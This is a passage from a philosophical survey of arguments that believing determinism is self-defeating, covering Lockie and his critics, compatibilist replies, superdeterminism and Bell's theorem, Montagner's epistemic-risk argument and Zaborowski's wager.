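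He concludes that such sceptics must either accept that people can sometimes do otherwise or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". He tentatively recommends giving up the principle. The example of the man in the tinfoil hat supports this option, because we call him irrational without first asking whether he could have stopped. The drawback is that sceptics use the principle elsewhere. Some rely on it to argue that people aren't responsible for actions they couldn't have avoided. So the argument may weaken their case against moral responsibility, but it doesn't show that they can't rationally believe anything.

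### Being the source of one's belief

A critic can drop the demand for alternatives and say that a rational belief must come from the thinker. Lockie also makes an argument of this kind, which Kearns summarises. To be justified in believing determinism, a determinist must believe it partly because of something that justifies it. But if determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determine the belief, and nothing existed at the Big Bang that could justify anything. Kearns replies, much as van Inwagen replied to Lewis, that the distant past may have produced the belief through later causes, including the determinist's evidence.

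Chevarie-Cossette considers a subtler version. Some free will sceptics argue that to be responsible for an action, a person must also be responsible for what led to it, and for what led to that, and so on. A child soldier may fight willingly, but he didn't make himself, and the commitments he acts on are not fundamentally his. If nobody is the true source of their actions for this reason, the same seems to be true of their beliefs. And rational belief seems to require that a person's reasons be their own. It would be irrational for Chief Inspector Japp to conclude from an earring in the room that the killer was a woman if he didn't believe the earring was there.

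But Japp only has to notice the earring. He doesn't need a reason of his own for having noticed it, and then another reason for that one. Some philosophers think that chains of justification end in things that are evident without further reasons, and others think that beliefs can support each other. Neither view requires a thinker to be responsible for everything that made him the thinker he is. So the argument uses "source" in two senses, and a free will sceptic can say that people believe things for their own reasons without being the ultimate source of those reasons. But Chevarie-Cossette adds that sceptics have to admit that people also act for their own reasons in this ordinary sense.

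### Does judging commit anyone to a duty?

Zanetti asks why Lockie's conclusion should trouble a determinist. The determinist can agree that she hasn't met any duties as a thinker, since on her view there are none, and say that her belief is justified in another sense, because she has good evidence or used a reliable method. Lockie accepts that there are several good notions of justification. To show that determinists defeat themselves, he therefore has to show that anyone who judges determinism true is committed to thinkers having duties.

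Zanetti proposes that a person who judges one thing is committed to another only if it would be irrational (or impossible) to make the judgment while denying the other thing or remaining undecided about it. The detective can't rationally say "The suspect did it, but I have no evidence whatsoever", so his judgment commits him to having evidence. He also can't comfortably add that he wasn't careful, because then he may have missed something important. But he could say, "The suspect did it, I have good evidence, and I was careful, though I don't believe that anyone has a *duty* to be careful." He might be wrong about duty, but that view gives him no reason to doubt that the suspect is guilty.

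Someone who makes a judgment may still seem to be saying that others ought to believe it too. Zanetti explains this without appealing to duties. A determinist takes her view to be correct and well supported, and that is enough to invite others to share it. Lockie also can't claim that judging commits her to a duty to *believe* determinism, because he agrees with Alston that people have no control over their beliefs and so have no duties to believe anything.

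Lockie's most general claim is that anyone who urges us to stop thinking in terms of duties must be saying that we *ought* to stop. He calls this the last "ought". Zanetti takes it to be the duty to aim at truth, and compares aiming at truth with archery. An archer can aim at the centre of the target, and think it good to hit, without believing that anyone has an obligation to aim there. Similarly, someone can seek the truth about free will and conclude that nobody has any obligations, including an obligation to seek the truth.

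Zanetti adds that Lockie's argument would be unsatisfying even if it worked. Philosophers often use such arguments against sceptics who say that we have no grounds for believing in an external world. If we can't help believing in one, and nobody has evidence against it, that is some comfort. But determinists claim to have evidence that we are not free. If both they and Lockie are right, we can't think without presupposing something that the evidence shows to be false. In *Robert Lockie's Transcendental Arguments against Determinism*, Koszkało (2024) also concludes that Lockie's arguments are ineffective.

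### Externalism applied to everything

*Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology* (Lockie, 2019) responds to the suggestion that determinists can simply switch to another notion of justification. Lockie himself uses externalist notions such as reliability, but he objects to a "totalising" externalism that would use nothing else. Its defenders would have to decide whether to accept externalism, and defend that decision, without ever appealing to what a person ought to think. Lockie had seen only abstracts of the other papers in the issue, so he doesn't answer their arguments in detail.

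Lockie doubts that anyone has shown this to be possible. He compares the suggestion with a remark by the philosopher Paul Churchland, who wanted to replace the everyday concepts of belief and desire with a new framework: "we need only construct it, and move in". Lockie asks whether creatures like us could live in such a framework. He also quotes the last sentence of Alvin Goldman's 1967 paper on knowledge, where Goldman says that whether someone knows something is partly a causal question, but that "of course" the correct analysis of knowledge is not. Lockie suspects that Goldman saw the danger of applying his theory to itself.

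Goldman can be read more simply. Whether 91 is prime isn't a causal question, but whether a schoolgirl knows the answer may depend on how she arrived at it. Similarly, a philosopher's belief in reliabilism may be justified if a reliable method led to it, even though reliabilism isn't a claim about that philosopher's history. So the theory can apply to itself without contradiction. Because philosophers who use similar methods often disagree, belief in reliabilism may turn out to be unjustified by its own standard, but that wouldn't make the theory incoherent.

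Zanetti's objection requires only that a person can judge determinism to be true, and have good evidence for it, without first accepting that thinkers have duties. It doesn't require anyone to give up every "ought" in their thinking, which Lockie is right to say is hard to imagine.

### Claims that are either false or unsupported

Some determinists may be tempted to shrug at all this and say that even if nobody can have a reason to believe determinism if it is true, it may still be true. Chevarie-Cossette argues in a separate paper that people can't reasonably believe a claim on those terms. He defends a general principle, which lies behind his reply to Streumer about the theory that there are no reasons for anything:

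*If we know that a claim is either false or unsupported by reasons, then we have no reason to believe it.*

As in that reply, the idea is that any reasons for such a claim would be misleading. He compares the believer to someone who has to remove a slotted screw, knowing they will have either the wrong screwdriver or none. They might still get the screw out if it happened to be loose, but nobody could reasonably expect them to.

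Chevarie-Cossette denies that the principle would let people ignore all future evidence for such a claim, because it applies only as long as they know that the claim is either false or unsupported, and they might later learn something that takes away this knowledge. One objection is that the principle goes too far. Mike reads a headline about floods in Hackney and then learns from a much better source that the weather there is dry. The headline may still be a very weak reason to think that it is raining. Chevarie-Cossette is willing to say "insufficient reason" instead of "no reason", but he points out that this wouldn't help someone who went on believing the claim, because any further argument for it would be misleading too.

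The principle shows that critics of determinism are using a legitimate strategy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for instance, argued that if determinism is true and we lack free will, nobody could responsibly think it wise to believe so, because nobody would have any choice about it. Chevarie-Cossette accepts this strategy but rejects Dworkin's premise, because he thinks a person can believe something responsibly without having chosen to.

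Lockie's argument has a similar gap. Chevarie-Cossette's principle is about reasons, while Lockie's five premises are about duties. As Elzein and Pernu argue, the reason to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 comes from the arithmetic, and it is just as strong for someone who has no choice about believing it. Their example is a five-year-old who works out that 5 × 5 = 25. Nobody would have blamed her for a wrong answer, but she has a good reason to believe that the answer is 25. To use the principle against determinists, a critic would have to show that determinism removes evidence as well as duties.

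### The compatibilist's answer

Compatibilists can reject Lockie's first premise, that if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise. When we say that the detective could have sealed the room earlier, we may mean that he would have done so if he had chosen to. Or we may mean that he had a general ability to do so, which he would have used in slightly different circumstances, such as with his chief watching. Both statements can be true in a deterministic world. On this view, he and his careful colleague each had a duty they were able to fulfil, though only she fulfilled hers. Compatibilists can therefore keep "ought implies can" without concluding that only people who fulfil their duties have them.

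An incompatibilist will say that this isn't enough, because the detective couldn't have *chosen* to seal the room. He had no power over the distant past or the laws of nature, so he had no power over what they made inevitable. Kearns, following David Lewis, replies on the compatibilist's behalf that "no power over" can mean two things.

It may mean that nothing the detective does can affect the distant past or the laws. That is true, but he does affect whether the room gets sealed, so it doesn't follow that he has no power over the room. Or it may mean that he could not have done anything such that, if he had done it, the past or the laws would have been different. Compatibilists can deny this by saying that he was able to seal the room, and that if he had, the past or the laws would have been slightly different, though sealing the room would not have *made* them different.

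Lockie accuses compatibilists of equivocating here. Kearns answers that they are separating the two meanings to reply to each, but he also says it isn't clear who is winning this debate.

The same distinction answers another of Lockie's arguments, which Kearns reports. Lockie says that everything we deliberately do is an attempt to change or avoid something. He argues that if determinism is true, we can't change or avoid anything, so even trying to understand determinism is futile. But determinism doesn't stop people from changing things in the ordinary sense. A student who reads a book on free will may understand the subject much better afterwards, and wouldn't have without the book.

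Hard determinists can't borrow the compatibilist's account of duty without giving up part of their own view. They have to rely on evidence and reliability instead, or drop "ought implies can". But the compatibilist's kind of ability is especially well suited to thinking. We want an investigator who would have reached a different conclusion if the evidence had been different. Being able to reach the opposite conclusion on the same evidence would not improve her judgment, just as it would not improve the judgment of the woman who sees rain from her window.

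Lockie can reply that the alternatives matter earlier, when she decides whether to reread the witness statements. They may well affect how much credit she deserves for her diligence. But once she has reread the statements carefully, they support her conclusion equally well whether or not she could have decided not to.

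## Whether determinism could shut an inquirer off from the truth

Ted Honderich thought the real force of Epicurus's complaint against determinists lay in the worry that a careful inquirer could still go wrong for lack of evidence. In *A Theory of Determinism* (1988), he argued that if causes necessitate the beliefs we acquire, they exclude us from other possible facts and inquiries. These might have given us new knowledge or shown that something we take for knowledge is false. Honderich regarded determinism as an empirical theory, and A. J. Ayer agreed in "Psychoneural Pairs," a review in the *London Review of Books*, so the facts we never meet might include evidence against determinism.

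Kevin Magill replied in 1992 that determinism might also guarantee some discoveries that undetermined inquirers could miss. Suppose a box of letters in an archive would overturn a historian's account of a war. If causes make her skip the box, she will never correct her mistake, but they may instead guarantee that she opens it and finds the letters. An undetermined historian with the same training and curiosity might open the box or leave it shut. Magill concluded that determinism leaves seekers of knowledge no worse off than indeterminism does.

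This seems right. If 30 out of 100 determined historians are bound to open such a box, and each of 100 undetermined historians has a 30 per cent chance of opening it, both groups will make about 30 discoveries. Honderich could say that the 70 determined historians who miss the letters never had a chance of finding them, but the other 30 were certain to find them.

An unopened box also doesn't take away knowledge that the historian already has. If her account of the war is true, the box can't contain proof that it is false, though it might contain a misleading forgery. If her account is false, she never knew it. The box matters more if she argues that her account must be right because she has never found evidence against it. That argument is good only if she would probably have found such evidence had there been any. If something steers her away from exactly the boxes that contain it, her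 failure to find any doesn't support her account.

### Looking only while things fall

Alessio Montagner's *Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism* quotes a 2014 book in which the Swiss physicist Nicolas Gisin says that without free will we could never decide to test a scientific theory. In his extreme example, objects might tend to fly up into the air, but our programming would make us look only when they were "in the process of falling", so we would have plenty of evidence for a false theory. *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (Palmer 2026) quotes a similar worry from the physicist Anton Zeilinger. He thought that if experimenters lacked free will, nature could determine their questions in a way that led them to a false picture of nature.

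Suppose that 90% of objects fly up and the rest fall. If a woman looks at 50 objects, and only at falling ones, she will think that everything falls. But if she looks whenever a kitchen timer unconnected to the objects rings, about 45 of the 50 she sees will be flying up. Causes may determine every glance in both cases. She goes wrong in the first case because her glances are correlated with what the objects are doing, and determinism doesn't imply such a correlation.

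Free will doesn't rule out such a correlation either. If falling objects land with a crash and rising ones are silent, people will freely turn to look at the ones that fall. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, give a real example of a biased sample. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected the voting intentions of 2.4 million Americans, 57 per cent of whom favoured the Republican Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by 62 per cent to 37. The magazine's method reached mostly wealthy people, and it would have done so whether or not the editors chose it freely.

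### Bell's theorem and the fair-sample assumption

Some physicists have proposed that a correlation like the one Gisin imagined exists, though only in certain experiments on very small things. Their proposal, called superdeterminism, responds to a theorem John Bell proved in 1964.

Physicists can produce pairs of photons (particles of light) whose behaviour remains linked even when they are far apart. Each photon meets a polariser, a filter that either absorbs it or lets it through. When the two polarisers are at the same angle, both photons always do the same thing. This suggests that the photons left their source with matching instructions, such as "pass at 0 degrees, pass at 30, stop at 60". Physicists call whatever plays this role *hidden variables*.

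Bell showed that such instructions can't explain all the results unless we give up another plausible assumption. One version of his argument uses three angles:

1. When the polarisers are 30 degrees apart, the two photons behave differently in 25 per cent of pairs.
2. So the instructions for 0 and 30 degrees differ in 25 per cent of pairs, and so do the instructions for 30 and 60.
3. The instructions for 0 and 60 can differ only in pairs where one of those other two differences occurs. So they differ in at most 50 per cent of pairs.
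4. But when the polarisers are at 0 and 60 degrees, the photons behave differently in 75 per cent of pairs.

The argument assumes that neither photon's behaviour depends on the angle of the distant polariser, and many physicists and philosophers conclude that this assumption, known as locality, is false. But the argument also compares different batches of photons, since nobody can measure the same pair at all three combinations of angles. It assumes that each batch is a fair sample of all the pairs. This is *statistical independence*, which physicists write as

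ρ(λ | a, b) = ρ(λ)

Here λ stands for the hidden variables, a and b are the settings of the two polarisers, and ρ(λ), as Waegell and McQueen interpret it, is the proportion of pairs with a given λ. The equation means that this proportion is the same whatever settings the experimenters use.

Superdeterminists reject statistical independence. If the pairs that meet polarisers at 0 and 60 degrees are not a fair sample, their instructions can differ 75 per cent of the time even though this isn't true of pairs in general. Experimenters have tried to rule this out by using random number generators, or light from distant quasars, to set the polarisers. But a superdeterminist can answer that the generators and quasars share a past with the photons that goes back to the Big Bang. According to a letter in *Physics Today* about the superdeterministic loophole, no experiment has closed it.

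### Would science survive?

As *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) notes, critics commonly object that superdeterminism denies free will and is conspiratorial. In *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to summarise the theory without prejudice and apologised because the result still sounded "like a parody".

A more serious objection is that all experiments depend on fair samples. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser pointed out in 1976 that someone can always conjecture that a hidden common factor controlled an apparently random choice. If we take such conjectures seriously, we must dismiss all experimental results. *The Burden of Fundamentality* (Cafiero, Molinari and Hance, 2026) describes how the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this reasoning to that of a tobacco industry defender. When shown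 that smoke causes cancer in randomly chosen animals, the defender insists that the random procedure must have picked the animals that were going to get cancer anyway.

Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan argue that a theory on which statistical independence fails everywhere would undermine the reasons for believing it, since those reasons would come from experiments. This argument closely resembles the charge that belief in determinism is self-defeating, but it is much stronger. Accepting that random samples are systematically unrepresentative gives a person a specific reason to distrust experiments, whereas accepting only that every event has a sufficient cause does not.

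*Rethinking Superdeterminism* (Hossenfelder and Palmer, 2019) replies that statistical independence is a mathematical assumption within a theory, and that nobody can test it directly because it concerns measurements that nobody made. If a pair of photons met polarisers at 0 and 30 degrees, the laws of nature might rule out any universe in which that same pair met them at 0 and 60. Hossenfelder and Palmer give the example of the Lorenz model, a simple mathematical system that settles into a small part of the range of states one could write down for it and never visits the rest. Waegell and McQueen report a further reply, that the initial conditions needed for superdeterminism might look common, and not finely tuned, if we counted only the states that the laws allow.

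Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, adds that a correlation between the settings and the hidden variables doesn't mean the hidden variables control the experimenter. The experimenter can choose the settings just as she does in ordinary quantum mechanics, and what happens to the photon then depends partly on her choice. Hossenfelder also says that statistical independence describes large objects well, even if it fails at the most basic level.

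Waegell and McQueen are not persuaded by the reply about initial conditions, because experimenters would still have every reason to think, wrongly, that they could have measured a given batch of photons at other angles. *Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (Nikolaev and Vervoort, 2022) defends superdeterminism but acknowledges that others have found some of Hossenfelder and Palmer's arguments unclear or inadequate.

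Hossenfelder's point about large objects seems to be the best defence of ordinary knowledge. Waegell and McQueen agree that it is consistent. In principle, the same coin tosses could assign patients fairly to the two groups of a drug trial and also choose polariser settings that produced an unfair sample of photons. But superdeterminists need to explain why sampling is unfair only in experiments like Bell's. Giacomo Andreoletti and Louis Vervoort say that the hidden variables are not everyday properties but belong to a theory of everything, which physicists have yet to find. Cafiero and colleagues object that a theory's proponents have to show that it is fundamental, and can't simply assume this to escape criticism. Waegell and McQueen call superdeterminism "pre-scientific", because its defenders have so far produced only simple models and no compelling tests.

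In the most recent version of his theory, Palmer tries to avoid the problem by distinguishing the approximate settings people choose from the exact ones, which nobody controls. An experimenter can freely set the arms of an instrument to equal lengths, but only to a certain accuracy, since a passing gravitational wave may change them slightly. In his theory, statistical independence holds for the approximate settings and fails only for the exact ones. If this works, it answers Gisin's worry, because what people decide to look at would not be correlated with the hidden variables. Waegell and McQueen had criticised an earlier version from 2024, which they thought violated locality rather than statistical independence.

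### Why determinism doesn't imply the correlation

Determinism and superdeterminism are about different things, although the name "superdeterminism" suggests a stronger form of determinism. The deterministic pilot-wave theory of de Broglie and Bohm, as physicists usually understand it, satisfies statistical independence. The photons' state and the polarisers' settings can vary separately, and the theory accounts for Bell's results by being nonlocal. Bell himself expected that in a serious deterministic theory, complicated systems such as computers would supply settings that were "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand".

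There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. Detlef Dürr and Stefan Teufel studied a Galton board, on which balls bounce off rows of pegs into boxes. Even if strict laws govern every bounce, most initial conditions make the balls go left and right about equally often. A ball that always went left would need very unusual initial conditions.

Conversely, statistical independence can fail without determinism. Waegell and McQueen imagine goblins who inspect the photons and then tamper with the experimenters' brains so that nobody chooses a setting that would reveal the truth. The goblins could do this of their own libertarian free will. Pure chance could also mislead us. A million tosses of a fair coin could all land heads, and people who saw only those tosses would form a false theory about coins.

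In *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, Waegell (2026) uses a pack of cards to show how well hidden the correlation has to be. If people dealt a pack face down into two piles and always got all the red cards in one and all the black cards in the other, they could turn the cards over, notice the pattern and stop trusting their way of dealing. This pattern alone would therefore not make the world superdeterministic. In a superdeterministic world, the correlation can involve features that nobody can see, and can persist even when people use a method that has passed every test. Waegell adds that a good sampling method can still produce representative samples if determinism is true.

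Because of Bell's theorem, someone who wants a theory to be both deterministic and local, as Hossenfelder and Palmer do, has a motive for giving up statistical independence. Determinists have no such motive if they accept the pilot-wave theory or the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality.

### Montagner's argument from risk

Montagner thinks that Gisin's remark contains a better argument than philosophers have noticed. Determinism might put us in a world where we are bound to believe falsehoods, and Montagner argues that this risk is enough to deprive us of knowledge. Since people can also form false beliefs freely, he has to show that the risk is greater if determinism is true.

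He starts from the possible worlds in which the same person forms the same belief, by the same method and at the same time. He calls a belief *vulnerable* if it is false in at least a certain proportion of these worlds, and *risky* if it is false in at least that proportion of the ones that are very close to the actual world. He leaves the exact proportion open. His five axioms are, in words:

1. The initial state of the universe is either necessary or random. If it is random, every possible initial state was equally likely.
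2. If an event depends only on the initial state, and that state is necessary or random, then any two worlds we compare with respect to that event are very close.
3. If all worlds are very close to each other, every vulnerable belief is risky.
4. No risky belief is knowledge.
5. Some vulnerable beliefs are knowledge.

Montagner supports the fifth axiom with the example of a clock so fragile that it is broken in 99 per cent of the relevant worlds. If the clock is working now, and you have good reason to think so, you can still learn the time from it.

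Montagner takes determinism to mean that every event depends only on the initial state of the universe. If determinism is true, then by the first two axioms every possible world is very close to every other. The distinction between vulnerable and risky beliefs disappears, so no vulnerable belief is knowledge. This contradicts the fifth axiom, so determinism is false. Montagner checked the derivation with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and used another program to show that the axioms are consistent and that none follows from the others. Because the derivation is valid, a determinist has to reject an axiom.

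### How close are other possible worlds?

The second axiom is the obvious one to reject. Philosophers usually define safety in terms of similar situations, and Montagner concedes that his argument doesn't work if closeness just means similarity, because worlds are no more alike under determinism than under libertarianism. He therefore measures closeness by adding up differences only in the factors on which the event depends. A factor that comes in amounts, such as distance, adds more when the amounts differ more. A factor with unordered values, such as which face of a die comes up, adds the same small quantity whenever the values differ, so worlds that differ in only one unordered factor are very close.

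His reason is that a ball on the tip of a cone is at greater risk of falling than a ball on a flat surface, because a smaller push is enough. But if the roll of a die decides whether each ball gets a big enough push, the two are equally at risk, however large a push each one needs.

Montagner then treats the entire initial state of the universe as one factor with unordered values. His own example, a plane that lands safely if at least two of three factors are favourable, shows the effect. The factors could be three engines, each of which either works or fails, with all three in fact working. If each engine counts as a separate factor, only worlds with at most one failure are very close. If the initial state is the only factor, all eight worlds are very close.

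| Engines that fail | Number of worlds | Outcome | Very close if engines count separately? | Very close if only the initial state counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Lands | Yes | Yes |
| One | 3 | Lands | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 3 | Crashes | No | Yes |
| Three | 1 | Crashes | No | Yes |

A passenger believes that her plane will land. Her belief is false in none of the four close worlds on the first way of counting, and in four of the eight on the second. The plane is the same in both cases, and it would still take two separate faults to bring it down. It is hard to believe that she is in more danger just because each fault would have had causes going back to the beginning of the universe.

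Montagner argues that modern physics forces us to count in the second way, because the quantum state of the universe does not divide into independent local states, so changing any part changes the whole. In one sense this is true, just as moving a single pawn gives a different chess position, but two chess positions can differ by one pawn or by twenty pieces. Similarly, rotating one particle of an entangled pair produces a new state of the pair, yet no measurement on the other particle alone would reveal the change. So even for entangled particles, it makes sense to ask where two states differ and by how much.

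Physicists also have a standard measure of distance between quantum states. Montagner sets it aside because he thinks it describes how well experimenters can tell states apart, not any natural order among the states. But this doesn't show that the states have no order. In Newton's physics, for example, an initial state consists of the positions and velocities of particles, which are quantities. Montagner replies that a determinist who divides up the initial state abandons a scientifically robust form of determinism. The pilot-wave theory seems to be a counterexample, since it allows the state of a photon pair and the polariser settings to vary separately. Waegell mentions an extreme theory in which everything in space and time shares one indivisible state, but determinism doesn't imply that theory.

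The first axiom causes a further difficulty. If the initial state is necessary, no other initial state could have occurred, yet Montagner still counts worlds with other initial states as close enough to make a belief risky. It is odd to tell someone that she could easily have been wrong because of worlds that could never have existed.

### Would perception be safer in an undetermined world?

Montagner says that libertarians avoid the problem because possible worlds can also differ in people's free choices. To see how much this helps, suppose a woman on a cliff sees a seal among the rocks below, but her belief that it is a seal is vulnerable because the grey shape is a rock in most of the worlds where she would form that belief by looking from there. No free choice affects whether the shape is a seal.

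If determinism is false only because people sometimes choose freely, the initial state still determines whether there is a seal. In another possible world, everyone makes the same free choices, but a different initial state has led to a rock lying where the seal is. That world differs from ours in only one unordered factor, so by Montagner's measure it is very close. The inquirer's belief that there is a seal is then just as risky as it would be if determinism were true. Either she doesn't know that there is a seal even in a libertarian world, or the measure is flawed.

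A free choice could help her if it led her to check. Suppose she freely decides to climb down and look again. A world in which the shape is a rock, and she stays on the cliff still believing it is a seal, now differs from ours in two factors, the shape and her choice. Montagner has such cases in mind when he says that some choices may exclude some of the worlds in which a belief is false. But she gains a similar advantage if her decision to climb down is determined. Her method is now to look twice, and in most worlds where the shape is a rock, the second look would show her this. Those worlds no longer count against her belief, because she wouldn't hold it there.

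Montagner's formal conclusion, that some event doesn't depend solely on the initial state, is also weaker than his talk of free choice suggests. The random decay of one atom in a distant galaxy would make it true, but wouldn't help the woman know about the seal. Montagner accepts that he has not shown libertarianism to be the only alternative to determinism, or ruled out every conceivable form of determinism.

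### Zaborowski's wager

Zaborowski reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge without measuring any risks. He sees no contradiction in a deterministic universe, but he thinks nobody in it would know anything. Knowledge comes from inquiry and deliberation, he argues, and deliberation requires us to select between alternatives. If determinism is true, he says, we are like marionettes, and what looks like deliberation is only what we were bound to think. When one person persuades another, the change of mind happens because it had to, not through argument.

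Churchland's reply to Eccles applies here too. Even if causes produce our reasoning, it doesn't follow that we are like a marionette, which doesn't reason at all. Zaborowski would say that determined people don't really deliberate, since no other outcome is open to them. But the claim that deliberation requires more than one possible outcome needs a defence. Zaborowski allows that there may be a way of knowing determinism is true that he has missed, though he thinks it would require a vantage point outside the deterministic universe.

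Zaborowski then concludes that it is better to opt for the view that determinism is false and try to prove it, even though he finds determinism the stronger position on the evidence. He reasons that if determinism is true, we can never know that it is, but if it is false, we may be able to find that out. He admits that the attempt may fail, since a proof may not exist or may be beyond us. But he thinks we have nothing to lose by trying, because if determinism is true, we were marionettes all along.

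We have nothing to lose by rejecting determinism in advance only if determined people can't know anything. If they can, someone who rejects it in advance may end up with a false belief that the evidence could have corrected. We can also look for a proof that determinism is false without first believing that it is, just as a mathematician can look for a counterexample to a conjecture she thinks is probably true. A physicist who followed Zaborowski's advice so closely that she looked only for evidence against determinism would be making Gisin's mistake by choice, like someone who looks at objects only while they are falling.
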